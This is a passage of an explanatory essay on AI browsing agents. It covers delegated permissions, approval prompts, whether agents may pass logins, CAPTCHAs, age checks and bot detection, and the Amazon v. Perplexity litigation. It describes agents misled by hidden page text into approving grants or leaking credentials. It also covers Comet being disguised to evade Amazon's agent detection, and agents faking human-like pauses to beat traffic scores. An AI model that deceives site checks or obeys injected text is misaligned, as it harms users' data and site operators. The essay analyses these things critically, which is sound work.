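| What the agent can do | Nearly everything the account holder can do | Whatever the approved scopes cover |
| How long it lasts | Until the session expires or someone ends it | Until the token expires, or longer if the provider has a refresh token |
| How to withdraw it | End the session, which may log the person out too | Revoke that grant |
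| What the site can record | The person's account | The application, and in some newer tokens both the person and the agent |

Dradis' *Personal Access Tokens* describes a similar permission in a product for security teams, but there the user creates the token herself. An agent that sorts reported problems gets permission to read, create and update them, and the user can restrict it to one client's project. She can see when each token expires and when an agent last used it, and she can revoke one without affecting the others.

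Ordinary scopes are often too broad for a single task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a type of operation, whatever the details. For example, if a user asked an agent to buy coffee filters, a shop's "place orders" scope would also cover a $2,000 coffee machine, and the shop's server could not tell which order the user had wanted. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists OAuth extensions that help. One ties a token to a particular service, and another, Rich Authorization Requests, adds structured details, which could include the item and a price limit. *Beyond OAuth* proposes replacing scopes with permission for exactly the operations that the task implies. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the emerging industry standards for agents still use coarse scopes.

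Most consumer sites don't let users grant an agent even coarse permissions for ordinary errands, partly because of the work required. *AIP* (2026) notes that every organization needs its own server to issue and check tokens, unless it has already arranged to accept someone else's. The site also has to build an API that covers what its pages do. Scopes don't replace the site's own access rules, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that the service holding the data still decides whether to allow each request.

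A shop that earns money from advertisements and recommendations on its pages probably also has little commercial incentive to build a way for agents to bypass them. Agents therefore use the person's session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation because the site can't detect that an agent is acting.

Grants also create a risk, because an agent in a logged-in browser can press the button on the consent page, as Hossen's misled agents did. One remedy is to move the approval out of the agent's browser. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a process in which the agent's request goes directly to the service that manages the person's login. That service sends a prompt to a device she has registered, such as her phone, and issues the token only after she approves the request on that device.

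Hossen tested another remedy. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of the grants named in the user's task. The misled agents still sent their requests, but the service rejected every unauthorized one and accepted those the task had named. This check does not depend on the model or on the user's attention, but services would have to support it. It also blocks legitimate work when the user's request is too vague to name any grants.

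### An agent with fewer rights than its user

A company that runs both the website and the agent can impose limits without waiting for a standard. Token, a security company, did this with an agent called Rehearsal, according to Playtech's *Un agent AI creat pentru securitate a încălcat toate regulile de protecție*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Hacker News.

Token's Rehearsal agent answers questions about the company's platform by opening pages, applying filters and filling in forms in the user's own browser. Because it worked in the user's session, it had the user's identity and all their access, and the server could not distinguish its clicks from theirs. Token concluded that the product broke three of the company's own security principles.

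Token then gave Rehearsal fewer rights than its user. The agent can view dashboards but not change them, and it can't save anything without the user's approval. It doesn't fill in fields that contain secrets or send requests that the platform has refused. While it works, the platform dims and locks the screen so the user can see who is in control. Token also logs every action, including blocked ones, so an administrator can notice if an agent keeps trying something forbidden.

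Playtech does not specify whether Token's server or the agent's own software enforces these limits. If only the agent's software enforces them, other code running in the same session would still have the user's full rights. Server-side limits would be stronger, but the server would first have to recognize which requests come from the agent. Proposals for signed agent identity are meant to make that possible.

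An outside agent gets none of this automatically. It may fail to identify a password field or a button that permanently deletes a record. WebMCP, a proposal that Google and Microsoft support, would let sites specify for agents which actions are available and which have serious consequences. Until something similar is common, Token suggests that companies ask their software suppliers whether audit logs separate agents' actions from employees', and whether an agent's access can be limited to one task.

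### When to ask the person

Most of these designs ask the user for approval at some point. Chrome asks before the agent visits certain banking and medical sites, and before its password manager logs in. It also tries to ask before purchases, payments and messages, or to have the user complete the step. LayerX proposes a prompt before the agent reads private data in a logged-in account, because the agents in its tests readily copied credentials from GitHub.

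Evidence that people read such prompts carefully is weak, and older research on security warnings gives reason to doubt that they do. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, who is in dispute with the vendors, told Help Net Security that in practice the prompt to trust a project folder "provides zero protection to the user", though this is his opinion rather than a measurement. Trail of Bits considered showing users everything that enters the chat. It expects users to approve long documents blindly, which it calls "security theater", but thinks such reviews can work for short content.

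Stronger automatic checks can mean more approval prompts for the user. In their default settings, SPIDES asked for 1.84 approvals per completed task and SOPGuard asked for 0.22. For someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day, that is about 37 prompts with SPIDES and 4 with SOPGuard. SOPGuard asks less often because it checks for less. When Zverev and colleagues added prompts to SOPGuard until it matched SPIDES's protection, SPIDES completed more tasks with up to eight approvals allowed.

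The experiment assumes a user who never approves a harmful request. If a real user wrongly approved one in ten, about 10% of the attacks that depended on a single approval would succeed. More prompts would probably make users less careful, so a system that asks about every action could be less safe than one that asks about fewer.

Approval prompts can still help when they are specific. A person who asked for coffee filters will probably notice a request to pay $400 for an espresso machine, and checking it takes a few seconds. An abstract prompt is harder to judge. A pop-up that mentions only her email and a form would look the same whether the agent was copying an address she wanted copied or a code that an attacker wanted. Agents should therefore ask for approval only before a few actions that are hard to undo, and the prompt should show the item, amount or recipient. For deletions and payments,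 Token suggests requiring a passkey instead of a simple approval. A passkey normally requires the person's fingerprint, face or device PIN, so an agent that controls only the browser can't approve its own request.

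## Whether an agent may pass a login, bot or age check

Many web checks are easier for an agent to pass than a passkey prompt. Whether the agent may pass them is a separate question from whether it sees a secret in the process, because a site's operator may not want the agent there even if the password stays hidden.

Much of the recent argument comes from Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity over Comet, whose agent shops on Amazon inside customers' accounts. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon complained that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping worse and endangered customers' privacy. News publishers supported Amazon in court, while civil liberties and digital rights groups supported Perplexity.

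### What each check tests

A login checks whether a visitor has an account's credentials, which the site treats as proof of identity. Logins mainly protect account holders from impostors, but some also protect the site's income. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, describes registration walls, where readers must create an account, and paywalls, where they must usually pay as well.

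A CAPTCHA tests whether the visitor is human. In the original version, the visitor types distorted letters from a picture. W3C's draft *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021) explains that ticket sellers, email providers and other sites want such tests because a login alone does not keep malicious visitors out. Some systems show no puzzle but score each visitor's traffic for signs of automation. Sites can also use these scores to limit traffic, which protects their servers and, when supply is limited, other customers.

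An age check, which mainly protects children, tests whether the person is old enough. She may have to type a birth date, upload an identity document or show her face to a camera.

| Check | What it tests | Whom it mainly protects | Meeting the condition | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Whether the visitor is the account holder or acts with her permission | The account holder; sometimes the site's income | The account holder logs in | A thief uses a copied cookie |
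| CAPTCHA | Whether a human is present | The site operator and other users | The person solves the puzzle | A program solves it with nobody there |
| Traffic score or limit | Whether the traffic looks automated or excessive | The site's servers; other customers | The agent slows down | The agent spreads its requests over many network addresses |
| Age check | Whether the person is old enough | Children | An adult proves her age | A child enters an adult's birth date |

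A robots.txt file is a public list of the pages that a site's operator would like crawlers, programs that work through a site by following its links, to leave alone. It is not an access check, because nothing in it tests the visitor or stops a crawler that ignores it. IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard for these files, asks crawlers to honor the rules but states that they "are not a form of access authorization". The standard was also written for crawlers, so it fits poorly with an agent that opens three pages for one person.

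Terms of service are conditions that a person accepts, often when she opens an account, and they do not test anything either. If they prohibit agents and she uses one anyway, she may have broken an agreement, but neither she nor the agent has bypassed a check.

A bypass means getting past a check without meeting the condition it tests for, regardless of who clicks the button. If an agent stops at a CAPTCHA and the person solves it, the condition holds because a human was present. Identifying the condition is harder, because sites rarely state it. A login at the coffee-filter shop probably requires only that the account holder agreed to the visit, so an agent that logs in with her approval meets that condition. A bank that asks for a fingerprint before a transfer probably requires the account holder herself to be present.

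### The delegation argument

People who defend browsing agents usually start from what the person may do and reason from there to her software:

1. The person may do this on the site.
2. Whatever a person may do, she may do with a tool.
3. The agent is such a tool.
4. So the agent may do it for her.

Perplexity takes this view. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, it calls such software "agents of the user". *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues more fully that a service "stands in the user's shoes" when it opens only what the user may open, at her request and with her consent.

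The argument is attractive because everyone already uses software to visit websites. In a brief that Mozilla also signed, the digital rights group EFF (2026) warns that if a site could forbid any tool that changes how people use it, it could forbid password managers and screen readers. In 2020, Facebook had already threatened the developers of Friendly with legal action under anti-hacking laws because their small browser changed how Facebook looked and worked for its users.

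Each premise has exceptions, though, and several of them concern access checks in particular.

#### What the person may do

The publishers object to the first step, arguing that the right to grant access belongs to the site's owner, so an account holder can't pass her access on to a bot once the owner has told the bot's operator to stay out. They say she may let an agent in only if the site and the agent's developer have agreed to it.

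The ACLU replies that a customer may share her order history. She may read it, copy it or show it to a friend, so she may also show it to Perplexity. This argument is convincing for her own records, but less so for material that belongs to the site. A newspaper subscription lets her read the articles, but doesn't necessarily let her have software copy the whole archive. Having an agent summarize this morning's front page falls somewhere between those two uses, and the briefs don't settle whether she may do it.

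#### When the check is about presence

The second step isn't always true. A learner driver may hire a chauffeur to take her to her driving test, but the chauffeur can't take the test for her, because the examiner needs to know whether she can drive. CAPTCHAs, live face scans and fingerprint prompts are like the driving test. If an agent completes one, the site's operator doesn't get the information the check was meant to provide.

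Defenders of agents can reply that sites should not be free to require a person's presence for everything, since routine tasks such as reordering coffee filters don't need it. This reply has some force against a shop that adds a CAPTCHA to every page to keep rival software out. But it supports removing the check, and does not show that an agent that solves the CAPTCHA has met the requirement that a person be present.

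#### Whether an agent is like other tools

A screen reader reads the page aloud and the person decides what to do, whereas a browsing agent chooses many of the steps itself and can be misled by text on the page. A site therefore has reason to treat the agent as riskier than a screen reader, even if the person trusts it. Amazon (2025) made a related complaint in a letter to Perplexity, accusing the company of hiding Comet's agent from Amazon and so interfering with how Amazon manages security risks.

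An agent can also work at a volume no person could manage. W3C cites Cloudflare's estimate that a CAPTCHA takes a person 32 seconds on average. Someone buying tickets for one concert loses half a minute. A reseller making 10,000 purchases, with a CAPTCHA at each, needs about 89 hours of human work. The puzzle acts as a small price that only bulk buyers notice, and software that solves it removes the price. (The price was never prohibitive. W3C notes that attackers can also pay crowds of people to solve puzzles.)

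Ticket-buying software shows why the delegation argument needs limits. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued a company called RMG. As Goldman understands the murky facts, ticket brokers used RMG's software to buy scarce tickets, and RMG sent their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. A broker could defend each purchase by saying that he was free to buy a ticket and was only using a tool. But the fans who lost their chance at a ticket never agreed to brokers buying them this way.

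A person can give up only the protections that exist for her own benefit. She can let an agent into her shopping account because the login mostly protects her, but her consent doesn't entitle the agent to bypass a purchase limit that protects other fans or an age check that protects children.

One reply is that sites can limit volume directly. A cap of four tickets per customer limits people and agents alike, and an agent that reorders one box of filters puts about as much load on the shop as its owner would. This is a good answer for a single errand but a weaker one for the combined effect of many agents, and a cap per account does not stop a reseller who opens thousands of accounts. News/Media Alliance cites a report that AI bot activity has risen 300% since 2025 and complains of bandwidth costs and slower service. That figure covers all AI bots, including those that copy articles in bulk,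 so it is poor evidence about agents running one person's errands.

### Why sites refuse agents

Sites also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, Amazon's advertising business brings in $68.6 billion and depends on shoppers seeing ads while they browse. An agent that goes straight to the filters does not look at the ads. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. EFF points out that one of them, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon and can't compare prices with other shops.

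According to EFF, airlines including Southwest earlier used the same kind of legal claim against services that compared fares. EFF cites an estimate that undermining these services cost travelers $7.3 billion a year. A check that exists only to stop people from finding a lower price protects only the site.

Amazon gives different reasons. It told Perplexity that Comet did not offer customers the option of adding items to an existing delivery, which can mean slower delivery and more shipments. According to EMARKETER, it also argued that it has to filter out AI visits before it charges advertisers. Both problems are real but modest for a company of Amazon's size.

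In a public statement, Amazon compares Comet to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison only partly fits, because a delivery app is a business that stands between the restaurant and its customers, whereas Comet is also the customer's own browser. Perplexity has described the issue as people's "right to choose their own AI" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But a right to choose software doesn't oblige every site to accept it, just as shops don't have to take every payment card.

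A commercial motive does not make a refusal illegitimate. Paywalls are commercial, and few people think this entitles non-subscribers to bypass them. The motive does affect how much the refusal should weigh against the person's interests. Goldman sees difficulties on both sides. If every stated preference of a site had legal force, ordinary people would have to check whether they were allowed to visit each site before opening it. But Amazon made its wishes very clear, and operators need some power to refuse visitors in order to fend off attacks. He expects operators to claim more of this power than they need.

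### A blind user and a visual CAPTCHA

When a blind person tries to open an email account, the site may show her a picture of distorted letters. Her screen reader can't interpret the picture, and the site can't add a text version because bots would read it too. W3C's accessibility guidelines therefore permit CAPTCHAs only if the site also offers a version that uses another sense, usually hearing.

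The audio alternative often fails as well. Sites distort the sound to defeat speech recognition, and many audio players lack a reliable way to replay it. W3C cites an early news report in which four test subjects with good hearing found Hotmail's version unintelligible. Someone who is both deaf and blind can use neither kind of test.

Handing the puzzle over to her doesn't help, because she can't solve it. She could ask a neighbor to read her the letters, and nobody would object. If her agent read them instead, the site would still be admitting a human, which is the purpose of the check. This arguably meets the condition as defined above, because a human is present and directing the visit. On a stricter reading it is still a bypass, because a spammer's program could have given the same answer, so the answer doesn't show who was there.

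Of the cases considered here, the blind user's gives the best reason for letting an agent solve a CAPTCHA. The check has wrongly shut out someone it was supposed to admit, and opening one account harms nobody. But it is hard to make this a general rule, because anyone can claim to be blind. The agent could check for a running screen reader, though a spammer could start one too. A developer who allows the exception will therefore let in some of the people the check was meant to stop.

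The site is better placed to fix this. The New Zealand Government advises web developers to avoid CAPTCHAs where possible and reduce automated submissions in other ways. Until the site does, an agent can still look for the audio version, choose verification by phone if the site offers it, or write to the site's support staff for her.

### True and false birth dates

An adult asks her agent to order wine, and the shop requires her birth date. If the agent enters the true date, it has met the condition, because the check concerns her age, which doesn't depend on who types the date. Browsers have long filled in such forms automatically.

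Secrecy is also a concern with identity documents, because an agent that uploads a user's passport may read it. The user could upload it herself if the agent hands her control of the browser. A live face scan needs her to be present in any case.

Even if the birth date entered is true, the shop may store the result for the rest of the session, so a teenager in the household who uses the same browser that evening could pass without being asked. An agent that clears the site's data afterwards would reduce this risk, but the shop would have to check again next time.

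Suppose a 15-year-old tells his agent to enter 1990 as his year of birth. The delegation argument fails because he may not buy the wine himself. The agent would be bypassing the check because he does not meet the age condition, even though the form accepts any date and the agent needs no technical trick.

An agent usually can't tell how old its user is. If the user gives 1990 as his birth year, the agent has little reason to doubt him, and the responsibility is mostly his. If he has mentioned his ninth-grade homework, or asks for "a date that will work", the agent has good reason to refuse. It should also not make up a birth date when it doesn't have one, because although the user may well be an adult, the agent would be passing the check by luck.

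Some adults give false birth dates for privacy. If a woman born in 1982 enters 1980 when buying wine, her statement is false, but she hasn't bypassed the age check, because she is old enough either way. This is minor when the shop only needs to know whether she is an adult, but serious on an insurance application, where the exact date affects the price.

### An account on a site that bans agents

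In its dispute with Amazon, Perplexity says in a brief quoted by PPC Land that a user who isn't logged in must go through the normal login herself, "with no shortcuts or automated authentication", and must also authorize purchases manually. If that is accurate, nobody bypasses the login. Amazon's ban is in its terms, and Perplexity points out that these bind Amazon's customers, not Perplexity.

Perplexity's point helps Perplexity more than it helps the customer. She accepted the terms, so she may lose her account. An agent that knows of a ban should tell her before starting, so that she can weigh that risk.

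But when a site tries to detect and block agents, the block is an access check whose condition is that the visitor is not an agent. According to News/Media Alliance, Perplexity made Comet's agent look like an ordinary browser and, after Amazon learned to detect it, released an update that evaded detection. If so, Perplexity bypassed an access check, whether or not Amazon had good reasons for it. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, observes that browser agents use a site's ordinary buttons and forms, so people can use AI there "whether the site wants them to or not", but the fact that this is possible does not justify it.

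In August 2026 an appeals court lifted an order that had barred Comet's agent from Amazon, though Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves open claims based on terms of service. Apart from the law, much depends on what the person loses by complying with a ban on agents. A shopper who has to order by hand loses a few minutes, but someone whose disability makes the site very hard to use without an agent may lose access altogether, which gives them a much stronger claim against a blanket ban.

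### A journalist auditing a platform

A site's permission is a poor test of whether a visitor may pass a check when the visitor is investigating whether the site is breaking the law. A platform that discriminates, for example, has a strong reason to refuse an investigator.

The ACLU's brief describes several ways journalists and researchers use automation, which raise different questions about checks. ProPublica used software that simulated a customer without a Prime membership to study how Amazon ranked products by price. It reported that Amazon's method hid the best deals from many customers. Much of this work uses public pages and meets no access check. News/Media Alliance sides with Amazon but also defends journalists' right to scrape public pages.

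Other projects rely on volunteers. In the Citizen Browser Project, people used a special browser that shared what appeared in their Facebook and YouTube feeds. The delegation argument fits them well because they logged in to their own accounts and chose to share what they saw, except that their feeds also contain other people's posts.

Tester profiles are harder to justify by delegation, because the researcher isn't acting on anyone else's permission. To study discrimination, researchers planned to create fictional users of different races and genders on housing and employment sites, then compare what each was offered. The ACLU likens this to civil rights testing before the internet, when testers posed as tenants or job applicants. If a site requires real names, a fictional profile doesn't meet that requirement. The justification is the public's interest in uncovering discrimination, together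 with limits on the harm, such as withdrawing an application before an employer spends time on it.

Legal threats deter this work. The ACLU cites a survey of 167 researchers that found more than 100 studies of the social network X had been canceled, stalled or redirected. Over half of those interviewed said they feared that X would sue them. The survey dates from 2023 and can't show how many of the studies would have uncovered anything, but the number of studies affected suggests that a site's power to refuse access harms the public.

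An agent still has little basis for deciding whether to help when a user types "I'm a journalist" and asks it to defeat a CAPTCHA, because that claim is as easy to make as a claim to be blind. The ACLU's main examples involve scraping, browser extensions and test accounts. They support automated research but don't show that it requires software to solve tests meant for humans. An agent could reasonably help to collect public pages or analyze data from volunteers, and leave test accounts to researchers whose plan has been reviewed and who can be held accountable for it.

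### A bot check set off by speed

Suppose a person asks her agent to compare 40 coffee grinders at one online shop. The agent opens all 40 pages within a minute, and the shop responds with a CAPTCHA. She is a welcome customer and every page is public, so the only problem is how fast the agent opened them.

She could solve the puzzle herself, and her answer would be truthful because a human is present. But if the agent then continued at 40 pages a minute, the shop would have the same traffic as before and a misleading reason to tolerate it. Slowing the agent to one page every 15 seconds would deal with the cause. The agent would then need 10 minutes, which she could spend on something else.

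Waiting 15 seconds between pages reduces the load on the shop, but adding random pauses and wobbly mouse movements only disguises the agent as a human to get a false traffic score. If the shop blocks the agent even at the slower pace, it probably objects to automation, not speed. The agent should then stop, and she can open the remaining pages herself or try another shop.

### Whether a weak check still binds

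CAPTCHAs have been getting worse at keeping programs out for years. In 2021, W3C judged that algorithms could largely defeat the traditional picture, logic and sound tests. It cited a University of Maryland study in which Google's own speech recognition was used to pass Google's audio test 90% of the time. Models have since become much better at interpreting images and sound. If software can pass a test that many blind people fail, the test no longer separates humans from machines very well, and a developer might conclude that agents may as well ignore it.

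An agent does not have permission to pass a check just because the check is easy to pass. A cheap padlock on a garden shed means "stay out" just as clearly as an expensive one does. Likewise, when a CAPTCHA asks visitors to confirm they are not robots, an agent that clicks the box has understood the question and answered it falsely.

A check's weakness can still make it less clear what the operator wants to block. Many operators install a CAPTCHA to stop comment spam and have never thought about customers' shopping agents. When the check appears on a comment form, an agent that only needs to read the page can leave the form alone. When the check blocks the page itself, the agent can't tell whether the operator would object, and handing the check over to the person takes her about half a minute.

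A check that often fails to stop bots loses much of its justification because it still burdens honest visitors, which gives the site a reason to replace it. W3C prefers methods without puzzles because they do not shut out disabled people, but it warns that some collect personal data visitors might rather keep private. If agents routinely solve CAPTCHAs, sites will probably move faster toward such methods or demand a phone number or identity document from everyone. People who never use an agent would then share the burden.

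## The law on agents that pass a login or a technical barrier

When a site's checks fail to keep an agent out, its operator can go to court. In the United States, the main claim so far has been under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorized computer access. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish hackers, but victims can also sue under it. According to Cooley, a company that sues has to prove that the defendant:

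1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorization or beyond what was authorized,
3. and so obtained information
4. from a protected computer,
5. causing losses of at least $5,000 within one year.

Nearly every computer on the internet is a "protected computer", so disputes over browsing agents are mostly about who accesses the site and whose permission counts.

### Whose permission counts

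The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a user's permission in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place. Users let Power into their Facebook accounts, and it used that access to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its network address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

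The court decided that the users' permission was enough until Facebook's letter. It compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun; the bank may ban him, whatever the friend wants. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) concludes that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users share their passwords willingly. The court also said that neither breaking a site's terms of use nor getting around a blocked network address violates the CFAA by itself.

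In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a database he could use for work. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the CFAA, because he was entitled to see that record. The law covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not misusing information that a person is allowed to see. The Court compared this test to checking whether a gate is up or down, but did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too.

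In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit concluded that copying public LinkedIn profiles, which anyone can view without logging in, probably was not access without authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that hiQ was later found to have breached its contract with LinkedIn by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. The CFAA ruling helps an agent that compares prices on public pages, but not one that logs in to open a customer's order history.

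In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), law professor Orin Kerr proposed that someone using a shared password is authorized when acting on the account holder's behalf and within the limits she set, but not when using it for his own purposes. By this test, software that reorders her coffee filters would be authorized, but a provider that used the same login to collect her order history for advertising would not be.

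Liability is harder to assign when an agent is misled. If a hidden note makes the agent send the account holder's order history to a stranger, the agent has exceeded her permission, but neither she nor the provider intended that. Whoever wrote the note did, and so seems the more natural defendant. Kerr's test depends on what the account holder allowed, while in *Power Ventures* the platform could overrule her. Amazon's suit against Perplexity gave the Ninth Circuit a chance to decide which approach fits AI agents, but the court decided the case on a different point.

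### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to send an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognize and block its agent. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person.

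One defense for Perplexity was that its customers' own computers contacted Amazon. According to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon answered in December that this made no difference, because the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that she considered it a close question. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put it on hold by March 17, the day it was due to begin.

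On appeal, Perplexity argued that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law against competing software that their users had chosen to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). At the June hearing, the judges looked for an analogy. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key to enter Amazon's computers, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia, an investment site. That analogy would make the case resemble *Power Ventures*. Perplexity instead compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than a traditional browser, and that Perplexity itself had likened the agent to an efficient human shopper.

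#### The ruling of August 4, 2026

The three judges lifted the injunction without choosing between these analogies. They first considered whether Perplexity's computers communicate with Amazon's. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that the court found the clearest account of this in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which describes roughly these steps:

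1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The agent analyzes the page and sends information about it, with the user's instructions, to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with an operation to perform, such as pressing a button.
4. The agent performs it in the user's browser, which sends Amazon any further request.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. The court understood "access" as entering the computer system itself, and decided that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions was not access.

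The court then considered whether Perplexity was using the agent to enter Amazon's computers, and decided that the user was the one entering them, with the agent's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and the court reasoned that the agent, however advanced, is a tool and not a person.

That point alone does not clear Perplexity, because the definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes companies, and a company can use a tool just as a person can. The deciding question was whose tool the agent was. The court accepted that the agent depends on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers, so it could plausibly have said that both the user and Perplexity were using it.

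The court relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. The rule applied to Amazon's lawsuit because the CFAA uses the same wording for crimes and civil claims. The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

*Power Ventures* did not prevent this conclusion, because the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on permission. The judges also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a lower court found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Comet does more than the extension did, but in both cases the company's servers do not contact the site.

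The court decided the case on access, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon's letter had revoked Perplexity's authorization. Whether a shop can overrule a customer who wants to use an agent therefore remains unsettled under the CFAA.

The California claim failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly and also covers people who cause unauthorized access. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because a server that sends a browser instructions on which button to press seems to be at least one cause of the request that follows.

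### If the browser runs on the provider's servers

Suppose the person uses OpenAI's cloud browser to reorder her coffee filters. A computer that OpenAI runs then sends the request to the shop. The Ninth Circuit relied heavily on the fact that Perplexity's servers did not communicate with the shop in that case, so its ruling gives OpenAI much less protection.

OpenAI could still argue that the customer is accessing the shop. In his comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman cites the Cablevision case, in which customers recorded television programs on the company's equipment. The court decided that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case about different statutory language, but it shows that a company does not automatically count as the one acting because it owns the machine. However, the recorder stored a program the customer had picked, while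 a browsing agent chooses many of the steps for her.

If a court decided that OpenAI had accessed the shop, it would then have to decide whether OpenAI had permission. Under *Power Ventures*, the customer's consent would probably be enough until the shop objected. A provider that continued after a clear letter of objection would face much greater legal risk than one that had never heard from the shop. The shop would also have to prove its $5,000 loss.

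Wilson Sonsini advises agent developers to avoid direct connections between their systems and other companies' websites. That advice can conflict with good security, because a misled agent can do more damage in the user's everyday browser than in a cloud browser that starts with none of the user's sessions. A separate browser profile on the user's computer would be a reasonable compromise, since websites would still receive requests from the user's machine rather than the developer's.

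A court could also rule differently on a more independent agent. In the Amazon case, the agent worked on a task the user had just given it. If an agent decided for itself when to buy filters and from whom, it would be harder to call it the user's navigation aid. Ropes & Gray lists greater autonomy among the questions the court left open.

### What has happened since August

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). It called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). On September 10, the court left the ruling in place. Judge Milan Smith had written in the August opinion that the injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

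The lawsuit continues, and Amazon has filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradict something the company told the judges. The August ruling relied on a particular description of how Comet works and concerned only an early stage of the case. If Amazon can prove that the description was wrong in an important respect, Perplexity may lose the benefit of the ruling.

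*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on November 20, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity employees "doing the tinkering", might be viable. Such a claim could survive the August reasoning because, if employees ran the agent on Amazon themselves, for example to test it, Perplexity was arguably the user who accessed Amazon.

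Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that on December 1 the judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit against Perplexity but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed. The judge may have treated these claims differently because Perplexity's mobile version sends its requests differently, but this is a guess. The ruling means that the claims can go forward if the facts are as Amazon alleges, which Amazon still has to prove.

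### Contracts, other claims and the customer's own risk

The August ruling was about access under two computer crime laws. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, and showed shoppers a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that Amazon's reasons were complaints about Meta, although the Conditions of Use are an agreement with the shopper.

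One complaint was that Muse "appears to capture and store customer credentials". Meta says that secure storage lets Muse use passwords without seeing them. Both could be true, since Meta may still be storing the passwords even if Muse can't see them.

A site that does not want to sue its customers has other possible claims:

| Claim | Against whom | What the site has to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The customer, or a provider that accepted the terms itself | A single errand causes little measurable loss, and suing customers is bad for business |
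| Interference with a contract | The provider | It has to prove that the provider knew about the terms and knowingly caused customers to break them |
| Trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's property, here the servers | Whoever sends the requests | In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court required damage to the computers or impaired operation |
| Circumvention of a technical barrier | Whoever gets past it, or supplies a tool for doing so | It has to show that the barrier controls access to copyrighted work |

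Interference seems a fairly natural claim against a provider that has received a letter, because the letter proves the provider knew about the terms. Trespass looks weak against an agent on a single errand, because the agent adds so little load to the shop's servers.

The ruling also raises the question of whether the customer, if she is the one accessing Amazon, violates the CFAA by using an agent when Amazon bans them. Ignoring the terms probably isn't enough. *Power Ventures* rejected that theory, and the August panel was clearly reluctant to treat shoppers as criminals. Her position would be worse if Amazon closed her account and told her to stay away, and she then opened a new account for her agent. In most cases, though, the realistic penalty is losing the account.

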